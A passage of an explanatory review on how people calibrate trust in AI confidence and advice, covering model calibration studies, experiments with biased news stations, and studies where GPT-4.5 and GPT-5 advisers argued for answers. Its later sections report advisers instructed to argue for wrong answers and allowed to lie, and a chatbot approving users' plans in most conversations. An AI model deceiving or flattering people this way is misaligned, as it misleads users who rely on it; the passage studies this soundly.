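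The same words can also have different effects in different languages. In a second study by Rathi and colleagues, bilingual people saw a trivia question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They were more willing to rely on a reply that expressed doubt in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers often hedge out of habit, so people may reasonably read less doubt into a Japanese "I think". Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely express confidence unless asked, so users may be assuming that an answer is certain when the model hasn't said how confident it is.

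### Confidence in numbers

Language models often overstate their confidence when researchers ask them to give it as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues report that 11 models, most of them from 2024 or 2025, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

The size and direction of the error depended on how hard the question was. In one test, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average when the true chance was about 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%. In Li and Steyvers's terms, a user could correct both averages with a baseline trust of about −0.8 and a slope of about 2.3. People in the dot experiment learned changes of this size within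 50 trials, so users who get feedback may find this kind of miscalibration fairly easy to correct for.

An AI system's stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state that chance for each one. For the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its discrimination was 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these ratings to decide which problems to try first, while expecting most attempts to fail. The ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes. The model also made its forecasts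 before attempting the problems, which may be harder than judging a finished answer.

For other models, users are right to ignore stated confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8%, whether it was right or wrong, and its discrimination was 0.47. The reported calibration error implies that it answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. A user could learn to distrust the model in general, but its stated confidence would not help them tell which answers to believe.

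Reversed confidence, where a system is more confident when it is wrong, seems uncommon but can occur on particular cases. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question and asked them to match each one to its author's age and sex. Three of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, stated somewhat higher confidence when they were wrong (correlations of −0.14 to −0.27). Lee had picked texts that go against stereotype, such as a formal answer by a 17-year-old. If a model's confidence depends on how well a text fits a stereotype, it will be misleading on texts like these but may be sound on ordinary ones. Three texts are too few to show how often such reversals happen.

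Some recent models state their confidence much more accurately. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on text-labelling tasks. The median gap was 6.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 7.3 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, the three lowest in the comparison.

A newer model isn't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and scored them by the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses every answer and states 25% confidence scores 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.10, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.37, worse than older Google models.

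A user who switches models may have to relearn how to read stated confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several models on 34 chart-reading questions, each in three versions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time.

Users can't easily look up how a model's confidence compares with its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines developers' reports on more than 20 major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the reports included a measure of calibration.

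### Confidence that misleads only on some topics

Li and Steyvers's participants had to learn a relationship between confidence and accuracy that was the same on every trial. For a real model, the relationship can change with the topic. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini was about equally well calibrated in most subjects but notably worse in law and engineering. In the text-labelling study, Jev, a model built to return probabilities, had a median gap of about 16 percentage points, but its gap on a task about empathy was 54 points.

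No single baseline trust and slope can correct for this. Suppose the system from the first section, which is right on 98% of ordinary questions and 20% of unusual ones, states 90% confidence every time. That matches its overall accuracy, but a user would need to read "90%" differently for unusual questions. Researchers call a system multicalibrated if its confidence is accurate within each of many groups, such as topics, as well as overall. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that achieving this requires test data representative of the subject, which a user is unlikely to have.

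Reversed confidence would be much harder to notice if it affected only some questions. If it affected one question in ten, a user would need about 500 questions to see as many reversed cases as Li and Steyvers's participants saw in 50. From the other 450, the user would keep learning that high confidence is a sign of a correct answer.

The dot experiment also made the signal unusually clear. The standard AI's confidence had a discrimination above 0.99, compared with 0.71 for ChatGPT's forecasts about open problems and at most 0.78 for the internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues studied. Users of such models will see many more exceptions to any pattern between confidence and correctness. They will also see fewer errors if the system is usually right. In Li and Steyvers's learning model, an error at 90% stated confidence initially produces a prediction error of 0.89,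 while a right answer produces only 0.11, so most of the correction for overconfidence must come from errors.

Real users can sometimes check an AI's answers themselves, as when a programmer runs a piece of code. Li and Steyvers's participants could not, but they always found out whether the AI was right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied people who revised their beliefs after AI recommendations without explicit feedback, and found no overall sign that they learned over time.

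## Sources that point away from the truth

An AI system's answers, like its confidence figures, can be wrong more often than chance on some kinds of question. People can still use such answers by inverting them, but they first have to notice the pattern. The most direct evidence on whether people do this comes from experiments with invented news stations and computerised "feedback agents", not AI systems. People may expect more or less of an AI than of an invented news station, so these experiments are better evidence of how people notice the pattern than of how long they would take to notice it with a chatbot.

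### Four news stations

In the study by Schulz and colleagues, participants judged blue and green policies from the endorsements of five experts. Each participant dealt with four news stations in turn, with 28 trials per station. Participants knew that stations could be uninformative or biased, but not which kinds they would meet. The last two columns of the table give the confidence in blue that each station's report justifies under Bayes' theorem.

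| Station | Endorses blue when blue is better | Endorses green when green is better | Chance of blue if 3 of 5 endorse it | Chance of blue if 4 of 5 endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% | 19% | 68% |

In the first experiment, 123 American adults were told the right answer after each trial. Over their first seven trials with the opposite station, they neither followed nor inverted its reports on average, and did no better than guessing. They then began to invert its reports, and by the last seven trials they were almost as accurate as with the helpful station. Each block then ended with six trials without feedback, which covered every possible split of the five experts. On these trials, participants on average clearly inverted the opposite station's reports but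 still slightly followed the random station's.

Schulz and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted each station and how much it improved their decisions. For three of the four stations, the two ratings were about the same. The opposite station got the lowest trust ratings, but participants rated it as more useful than trustworthy, and some rated it very useful. A survey that measured only trust would therefore miss people who distrust a source but have learned to use it to make better decisions.

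### Learning about the world and the source at once

When people learn the right answer, they can count each expert's endorsement as a success or a failure and update their estimate with the Beta-Bernoulli rule. Without a definite answer, they have to use the same evidence to judge both which policy was better and how good the station is.

In the second experiment, 111 other people faced this harder problem. They saw the votes of an "Independent Council" instead of the right answer. The council consisted of five more experts, who each endorsed the better policy 75% of the time. The researchers explained the council's accuracy to participants in detail.

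Suppose a participant thinks a station is either helpful (90% likely) or opposite (10%). Four of its five experts endorse blue, but the council votes three to two for green. An expert at a helpful station is three times as likely to endorse the better policy as the worse one, so a lead of three endorsements from a helpful station favors blue by 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3). The council's lead of one vote favors green by 3 to 1.

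| Possibility | Starting weight | Station's report | Council's vote | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful station, blue better | 9 | 27 | 1 | 243 |
| Helpful station, green better | 9 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| Opposite station, blue better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite station, green better | 1 | 27 | 3 | 81 |

The products add up to 352. Blue is still the better policy with a probability of 244/352, or 69%, so the participant should conclude that the council was probably wrong in this case. The station is helpful with a probability of 270/352, or 77%. If the participant had instead learned for certain that green was better, the chance that the station was helpful would have fallen from 90% to 25%. People who trust a source can therefore conclude that evidence against it is mistaken.

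A trusting person who reasons this way will still detect the opposite station, because the disagreements accumulate. Schulz and colleagues simulated an ideal learner with no initial trust and found that it did almost as well with the council as with full feedback. The participants did much worse. In the first half of the trials, they followed the opposite station and were right less often than chance. In the second half, they mostly ignored it, which brought them back to chance. On average, they inverted it only in the six final trials, and then weakly.

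The council's errors can't explain most of this difficulty. Its majority was right about 90% of the time, so to a participant who treated the majority as the truth, the opposite station's experts would have seemed right 30% of the time instead of 25%. Participants may have used the council to correct their current answer but not to judge how accurate the station was, though the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

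They may also have relied more on their initial trust. Schulz and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant's answers and estimated that people initially expected a station's experts to be right 60% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. These figures are rough because the model had nine adjustable parameters, some with overlapping effects.

People can cope with a misleading source of information by ignoring it if they have another source. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* describes one participant whose adviser consistently misled him and who came to rely almost entirely on a separate cue.

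### Why a one-sided bias is harder to learn

People had the most trouble with the blue-biased station. With full feedback, participants who saw three of its five experts endorse blue were, on average, about evenly split between the policies, when they should have been fairly sure of green. Most of them interpreted its reports much as they did those of the unbiased stations. With noisy feedback, participants did not detectably adjust for the bias.

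Schulz and colleagues point out that learning this station means tracking two probabilities instead of one. A person who keeps a single tally of how often its experts are right will arrive at 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, so the station will seem nearly the same as the helpful one, whose experts are right 75% of the time. A single tally is enough for learning the opposite station, whose experts are right 25% of the time.

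Misreading the biased station also reduces accuracy too little to give people an obvious reason to suspect a mistake. Someone who always goes with its majority will be right about 75% of the time, compared with about 87% for someone who understands the bias and chooses blue only when at least four experts endorse it. Going with the majority of the opposite station would make someone right only about 10% of the time, which is hard to overlook.

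The station's systematic errors occur when green is better, but the user can't recognise such a case without already knowing the answer. The user sees only the station's verdict, and would do best to keep a separate tally for each one. A majority for green is right 98% of the time, and a majority for blue 66%. An AI code reviewer that approves most faulty programs but seldom rejects a sound one would have a similar pattern of errors.

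### Corrections that stop short

A bias can also shift every report by the same amount, which people could correct by subtracting that amount. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested whether people do this in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, where 200 participants played the manager of an art gallery. They repeatedly chose one of two paintings to sell, and an art agency estimated the price. Some agencies' estimates were $3 too high on average, some were $3 too low and some were unbiased. For the first 24 choices with each pair of agencies, participants also saw the true price. For the next 48, they saw only the estimates, although their bonus still depended on the true prices.

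Participants adjusted the biased estimates in the right direction but not far enough. Compared with how they treated unbiased agencies, they took about $1.90 off the high estimates and added about $0.95 to the low ones. When asked whether an agency's estimates tended to be above, below or around the true price, they answered correctly 62% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of agency; guessing would give 33%. Their answers became less accurate after the stretch without true prices.

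During that stretch, participants also tended to judge an unbiased agency too pessimistic if its partner's estimates were too high, and too optimistic if they were too low. They hadn't done this while they could see the true prices.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues think the incomplete corrections caused this. Suppose a painting is worth $23 and one agency's estimates average $26. A participant who subtracts only $1.90 will treat them as averaging $24.10. If half the estimates come from this agency and half from an unbiased one, the participant will value the painting at about $23.55. The unbiased agency's estimates, which average $23, will then seem 55 cents too low. The participant can lower their valuation or blame the unbiased agency, and people seem to do some of each. A newer version of the paper, *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs*, calls this "dual learning".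 This is another case of people learning about the world and the source at once, and here they blame the unbiased source for an error that the biased one introduced.

Correcting only partly for the agencies' biases may have been a sensible way to save effort. Each agency's bias raised or lowered its estimates for all paintings equally, so it did little to change which painting looked best. The researchers' simulations suggest that participants would have earned slightly more by ignoring the biases and concentrating on the paintings. People might correct more fully if they had to state a price, or if one agency reported only on some of the paintings.

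### Learning from a source known to be random

People sometimes fail to ignore a source even when they know how often it is wrong. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, the same three researchers had people choose between two slot machines at a time, one that paid out 75% of the time and one that paid out 25%. Participants never saw whether they had won. Instead, an agent reported the result, and the researchers had explained beforehand how often each agent told the truth. The least reliable agent told the truth half the time, so its reports carried no information.

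In the main study, 204 people still learned from this agent. They chose the same machine again about 5 percentage points more often after the agent reported a win than after it reported a loss, and this made their choices less accurate. On average they leaned towards believing the agent, even though the researchers had described it as a liar, which might have led people to believe the opposite of its reports.

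An earlier study with 104 people found no sign of learning from such an agent. The researchers suggest that its participants had less to keep in mind because they dealt with one pair of machines at a time, while those in the main study dealt with three. The earlier study was also half the size and could have missed a small effect. The researchers did not tell people in the main study that lying half the time makes an agent's reports worthless, so some participants may have known the 50% figure without drawing that conclusion.

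The main study also found that people believed good news more readily than bad. With the two agents that sometimes lied, they showed detectable learning only from reports of a win. People can believe an unreliable source's welcome reports and dismiss its unwelcome ones as lies.

### When inverting becomes right

On a yes-or-no question, a person with no other information should start inverting a source when their estimate of its accuracy drops below one half. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, with a prior of mean *p* and weight *S*, this happens when

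failures − successes > *S* × (2*p* − 1)

For a given prior, whether someone's estimate falls below 50% depends only on how far failures outnumber successes, not on the total number of answers. With a prior mean of 65% and a weight of 10, failures must outnumber successes by more than 3. Four straight failures are enough, and bring the estimate to 6.5/14, or 46%. With a prior mean of 90% and the same weight, the difference must be more than 8, which takes nine straight failures and brings the estimate to 9/19, or 47%.

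Real sources are seldom wrong every time. If a source is right 25% of the time, the excess of wrong answers over right ones grows by one every two answers on average. The first person will start inverting after about eight answers and the second after about 18. If the source is right 45% of the time, they will need about 40 and 90 answers.

A prior mean of 65% is close to the averages that Schulz and colleagues estimated. Each of their trials showed five endorsements, so the evidence built up quickly. If a learner started with this prior, gave it a weight of 10 for each policy separately and got full feedback, they would on average follow the opposite station for three trials and invert its endorsements from the fourth. Averaged over the first seven trials, following and inverting would roughly cancel out, which matches the participants' early behaviour.

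High initial trust delays inverting, but it also protects people from inverting a good source after bad luck. Suppose a source is right 60% of the time. The chance that its failures will ever lead its successes by *k* is (0.4/0.6) to the power *k*. The person with the weaker prior, who needs a lead of four before inverting, therefore has about a 20% chance of at some point turning against a source they ought to follow. For the person who needs a lead of nine, the chance is less than 3%.

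Which prior is better depends on how common reversed sources are. Schulz and colleagues note that a liar must know something about the truth, whereas a source of pure noise need not. Most bad sources will be uninformative, and a person loses nothing by being slow to invert their answers. An AI system can be wrong more often than chance without intending to deceive, if some kind of question has a misleading feature that regularly leads it to the wrong answer. But this is likely to affect only a few kinds of question, so a user has more reason to suspect reversal on those questions than in general.

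### More than two options

When a question has more than two options, knowing that one is wrong is not enough to identify the right one. The table shows how often a person with no other information can be right if a source is always wrong and the remaining options are equally likely.

| Number of options | Blind guess | Using a source that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
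| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

The point at which people should stop following a source also depends on the number of options. With four options, a source that is right 40% of the time is usually wrong, but its answer is still twice as likely to be right as any other if the remaining 60% is split evenly among the other three. The source is worse than a blind guess only when its accuracy is below 25%. The person with a prior mean of 65% and a weight of 10 would need to see 17 straight failures to reach that point, instead of the four needed with two options.

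These figures assume that the source's errors have no further pattern. If a source always named the option just before the right one, a person who knew this could find the right answer among any number of options. The art agencies' estimates could be any price, but were still useful to somebody who knew they were $3 too high. Inverting is the simplest case of learning such a pattern. Without a pattern, a person who learns that a chatbot's answer to an open question is wrong has ruled out only one of very many possible answers.

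### Inverting good advice

People could also make the opposite mistake and invert a source that is better than chance, which would lower their accuracy much more than ignoring it. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Their first judgements were right 62% of the time, and the AI was right 76% of the time. Compared with following the AI, ignoring it would lower accuracy by 14 percentage points, and inverting it would lower accuracy by 52.

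One way to tell the two mistakes apart is the measure that Molleman, Gradassi and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan biases in social information use*, used:

*s* = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who ignores the advice has an *s* of 0, and one who copies it has an *s* of 1. Values in between mean that the person discounts the advice, giving it only partial weight. A negative *s* means that the person moved away from the advice, as someone inverting it would.

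Studies of AI advice have found that people often discount it but rarely treat it as evidence for the opposite. In the photograph experiment, participants gave a probability, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise. In 98.1% of 60,252 pairs of beliefs, the participant either moved towards the recommendation or didn't move. No participant moved away from the AI on average by a statistically detectable amount. People moved furthest when the AI contradicted something they were sure of, which is where one might expect the most distrust. Those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised it by an average of 29 percentage points when the AI disagreed.

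Across all the photographs, however, participants moved only 7 points towards the AI on average, and their final judgements were right 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI. They estimated the AI's accuracy at only 67% to 68%, and even the half who had been told the true figure underestimated it. None of them received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the AI make a run of errors would have led some to believe the opposite of what it said.

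*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found the same pattern with pension investments. After receiving an AI's recommendation, 81% of 400 South Korean employees revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who revised moved in the recommended direction. About 4% of the whole group moved some other way, which wasn't necessarily a mistake because a portfolio has no single right answer.

People can heavily discount a political opponent's advice without inverting it, although such advice seems more likely to be inverted. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, asked 3,206 Americans to rate the truth of non-political headlines, showed them a rating from a Democrat or a Republican, and let them revise. The advice always matched the average rating of professional fact-checkers. With little money at stake, Democrats still moved towards a Republican's advice on average, but 69% less than towards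 a Democrat's. Republicans showed no significant difference.

The Democrats' discounting seems to have come from a sincere mistake. They believed that members of their own party were better at the task, although the two parties' average errors were almost identical. Raising the maximum bonus for an accurate final rating from 1 cent to $10 didn't reduce the discounting. Participants who received evidence that the other party had done better shifted their belief by about 19 percentage points in that party's favour. Zhang and Rand did not test whether these participants then took more of the other party's advice.

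Some studies could not have detected inverting. Molleman and colleagues asked 221 Americans to predict the 2020 election result in 20 states, and let them revise each prediction after seeing another person's. People gave more weight to their own party's supporters, although this time the difference came mainly from Republicans. But the main analysis covered only the 88% of revisions with an *s* between 0 and 1, which excluded any moves away from the advice and any that overshot it.

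The strongest hint of unwarranted inverting comes from three fact-checking experiments by Reinero, Harris and colleagues, reported by Nieman Lab. The researchers showed 1,217 people false tweets, followed by tweets correcting the claims. On average, the corrections reduced belief in the false claim by 4 to 9 points out of 100. But about a quarter of the time, people believed the claim more after the correction than before. This was 52% more likely when the correction came from the other political party.

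A person who thinks that political opponents deny true claims might reasonably invert their denials, treating them as evidence that the claims are true. But ordinary discounting could produce the same figures, because people who rate a claim twice on a 100-point scale seldom give the same number. Suppose changes in belief vary around their average with a standard deviation of 15 points. If corrections from a person's own party lower belief by 12 points on average, about 21% of ratings will still go up. If people give half as much weight to the other party, so that its corrections lower belief by 6 points on average, about 34% will go up. Apparent backfires would then be over 60% more common with the other party's corrections, even though nobody had inverted them. To tell inverting from discounting, researchers would need to measure how much ratings change without a correction, or give each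 person enough corrections from the same source to see which way that person's ratings move on average.

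## Conversational assistants that are always wrong

The news stations and art agencies in these experiments gave only a verdict or a number, so people could judge them by little except their record. A chatbot can also explain its answer, reply to objections and flatter the user. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues describe four experiments on whether people learn to stop believing an adviser that can argue for its answers.

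### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each: 15 on physics, six on probability, five on general facts and four on logic. In one, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it goes down). The questions are hard because the obvious answer is often wrong. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, although their average confidence was 64% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

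Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, in a text chat with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed adviser twice and an unhelpful adviser never. These conversations were about questions the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't spot a bad adviser by how often it agreed with them.

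In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. Jones and colleagues measured whether the participant adopted the adviser's answer and how far their confidence moved towards it. They scored confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of one's own answer) to +100 (certain of the adviser's) and halved the change. Someone who goes from 20% confidence in their own answer to 80% confidence in the adviser's moves 50 points.

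Some people would change an answer they were unsure of even without advice. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence. It is 50% for a participant with no confidence and zero for one who is certain.

### With and without feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 other students followed the same procedure but never learned the right answers. The final question in both experiments was one the participant was very unsure about, and the adviser's answer to it was correct for about half of the participants. The table shows how many participants adopted that answer.

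| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, participants relied on the unhelpful adviser much less than on the helpful one. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce their reliance on the unhelpful adviser.

The two experiments took place at different times, and participants knew very little about the final questions. Experiment 3 dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly decided which of 420 students would receive feedback, and they based the final conversation on the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer. Half the students had conversations, while the others saw only a bare hint, which named the supposedly correct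 answer without giving reasons.

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had never been right |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The 10-point difference between the unhelpful adviser without feedback (48%) and the helpful adviser could easily be due to chance, because with about 50 people in each group it has a standard error of about 10 points. It therefore doesn't show that a record of errors made the unhelpful adviser more persuasive.

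Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, in which about 90% of people followed the adviser even without feedback, so reliance had little room to rise. But in Experiment 3, feedback raised reliance on the helpful adviser from 38% to 67%, about as much as it lowered reliance on the unhelpful one. People who start out confident in their own answers can apparently gain trust in a chatbot when they see that it was right.

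Participants also learned from the feedback that two of the four confident answers they had discussed were wrong. Having seen the adviser get four questions right when they got only two, they had good reason to give up a fifth confident answer, although doing so was always a mistake in this experiment.

### Why the unhelpful adviser persuaded 61% in one experiment and 21% in another

Participants in Experiments 1 and 3 had the same evidence against the unhelpful adviser: four errors confirmed by feedback. The difference in how many switched, 61% in Experiment 1 and 21% in Experiment 3, comes mainly from the final question. In Experiment 1, participants' initial confidence averaged only 21%, so about 40% of them would have been expected to switch by chance. In Experiment 3, only about 3% would have been expected to do so. The adviser therefore persuaded about 21 percentage points more people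 than chance in Experiment 1 and 18 points more in Experiment 3. These effects are nearly the same size, although the first is statistically significant and the second falls just short (p = 0.067).

Following the adviser in Experiment 1 could be reasonable. Suppose a participant expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time and gives that prior a weight of 10. After four errors, the Beta-Bernoulli estimate is 9/14, or 64%. Under the formula for chance switching, a participant with 21% confidence has about a 60% chance of being right, so the adviser's answer is still slightly more likely to be correct than their own. A participant who is justifiably 95% confident should keep their own answer.

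### What conversation adds

Across Experiment 3, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and hints persuaded 17%. Jones and colleagues expected the adviser's record to matter more in conversation, where the adviser could build rapport. When participants received feedback, a perfect record raised adoption of the adviser's answer by 46 percentage points in conversation and by 19 with hints. But it multiplied the odds of adoption by about eight in conversation and about five with hints, a difference well within what chance could produce.

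An adviser's record and its arguments therefore seem to influence people separately. People learn whether an adviser's answer is likely to be right, much as they would with a news station, and arguments make the answer more persuasive whatever the record. Users who have learned to ignore an assistant's unexplained answers may still be persuaded by its explanations.

### Ignoring the adviser or inverting its answers

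Participants' choices in the final conversation don't show whether anyone inverted the unhelpful adviser's answers. The adviser always disagreed with the participant, so participants would have kept their own answer whether they ignored the adviser or inverted its answer.

In Experiment 1, changes in confidence help distinguish participants who ignored the adviser from those who inverted its answer. A participant who was 21% confident and ignored the adviser should have stayed near 21%, while one who inverted its answer should have become much more confident in their own. After the final conversation, participants were on average 76% confident in whichever answer they chose. If those who switched and those who didn't were about equally confident, people who adopted the unhelpful adviser's answer moved about 48 points towards it, and the others moved about 27 points away. With 61% adopting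 its answer, the average shift would be 19 points towards the adviser, as Jones and colleagues found.

People who kept their own answer therefore probably became more confident in it, as inverting would predict. But the same calculation also nearly matches the result for the mixed adviser (33 points, compared with 30 in the experiment), whose record gave nobody a reason to invert its advice. Defending an answer in an argument may make people more confident in it, whoever the opponent is. Experiment 3 doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because participants who began at 95% had almost no room to become more confident.

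The introductory conversations are a better test of whether participants learned to invert the unhelpful adviser's answers. A participant who had learned this should have abandoned their own answer when the adviser agreed with it. However, the published results on how reliance changed over these conversations cover only those in which the adviser disagreed. In Experiment 3, participants' confidence fell by an average of 8 points when the adviser agreed with them. But this average includes helpful advisers, and ratings that start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise.

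The experiments thus show that people stopped following the unhelpful adviser, but not that anyone inverted its answers. Few people would be likely to invert them after only four errors, which is just enough for a learner with a prior of 65% and a weight of 10 to pass the inversion threshold.

Participants also didn't know why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated two explanations for the unhelpful adviser's errors from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). They gave 5.7 to honest mistakes or bad information and 5.9 to instructions to argue for a wrong answer. People have good reason to invert the adviser's answers if they suspect such instructions, but more reason just to ignore them if they suspect ignorance.

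### Distrusting an adviser and following it anyway

After the last conversation in Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation, again from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.1 for the helpful adviser, 3.9 for the mixed one and 2.5 for the unhelpful one. Participants had also noticed how often their adviser was wrong. Yet 61% of those with the unhelpful adviser had adopted its answer in that last conversation.

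Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour describes this gap but doesn't explain it. The gap may arise partly because the rating was about advice in general, while the choice was about a question on which the participant was close to guessing. People who distrust an adviser can't infer the right answer from its advice unless they think of inverting it. The adviser had also just given reasons for its answer, and these may have seemed good even to somebody with a low opinion of it. Participants gave their ratings after learning the result of the fifth conversation, so they had slightly more evidence than when they chose. The comparison is also between group averages, which don't show how many of the people who followed the adviser also distrusted it.

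Participants' ratings of an adviser sometimes reflected its record even when their behaviour didn't. In Experiment 2, participants without feedback thought the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the other two, but followed all three about equally. In Experiment 3, however, the estimates that participants without feedback gave of how often the adviser was wrong didn't depend on its record, although they found the unhelpful adviser less persuasive and more likely to be deceiving them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular answer without being confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

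People can also rate an adviser highly without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it. Participants rated the chatbot almost a standard deviation more trustworthy than the human advisers. But average donations were £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

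This result doesn't show that people ignored an adviser they trusted. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £37 and the human advisers' £36, so people who followed either would have given about the same. The chatbot also approved of participants' existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Such agreement may earn high ratings while giving people no reason to change their minds.

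Low ratings in surveys also don't reliably predict behaviour. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) cites surveys in which most people say they don't trust AI to provide medical care or legal advice. Someone who says this might still accept a chatbot's explanation of a particular symptom, just as students accepted answers from an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

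### Language models and human advisers

The 263 adults in Experiment 4 discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. The adviser was right in either all four introductory conversations or two of them. For the final conversation, Jones and colleagues chose a question that the participant had answered confidently, and the adviser's answer was true about half the time.

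| Adviser | Adopted its answer after a perfect record | Adopted its answer after a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, participants chose GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in language models, but much of the difference may come from skill at arguing. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for human advisers. About half the time, the human advisers had to argue against their own answers. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

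Bad explanations could also be why a perfect record helped human advisers so little. Someone who hears a muddled argument for a correct answer may think the adviser got lucky. Participants noticed that human advisers with a perfect record had rarely been wrong, but rated their reliability at only 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for GPT-5.

A general preference for advice from machines is a less likely explanation. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, and about half of those talking to a person thought they were talking to an AI. These participants were about as likely to be persuaded as those who correctly thought they were talking to a person.

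### When the truth is easier to defend

Experiment 1 gave little evidence that false answers are much harder to defend than true ones. In the final conversation, advisers persuaded 82% of participants when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. If false answers were much harder to defend, people could learn which advisers were unreliable from the quality of their arguments, without feedback.

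Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which a language model disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether its answer was true. The model persuaded 81% of people when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident to begin with and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

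Almost all of the increase came from people whose answers were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of persuading them fell from 82% to 60%. For people whose answers were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are confident and right may have real knowledge that a false argument has to contradict, while those who are confident and wrong may be relying on an intuition that a good explanation can remove. True hints had no advantage over false ones when they came without arguments, which suggests that people need to hear the arguments to notice the difference.

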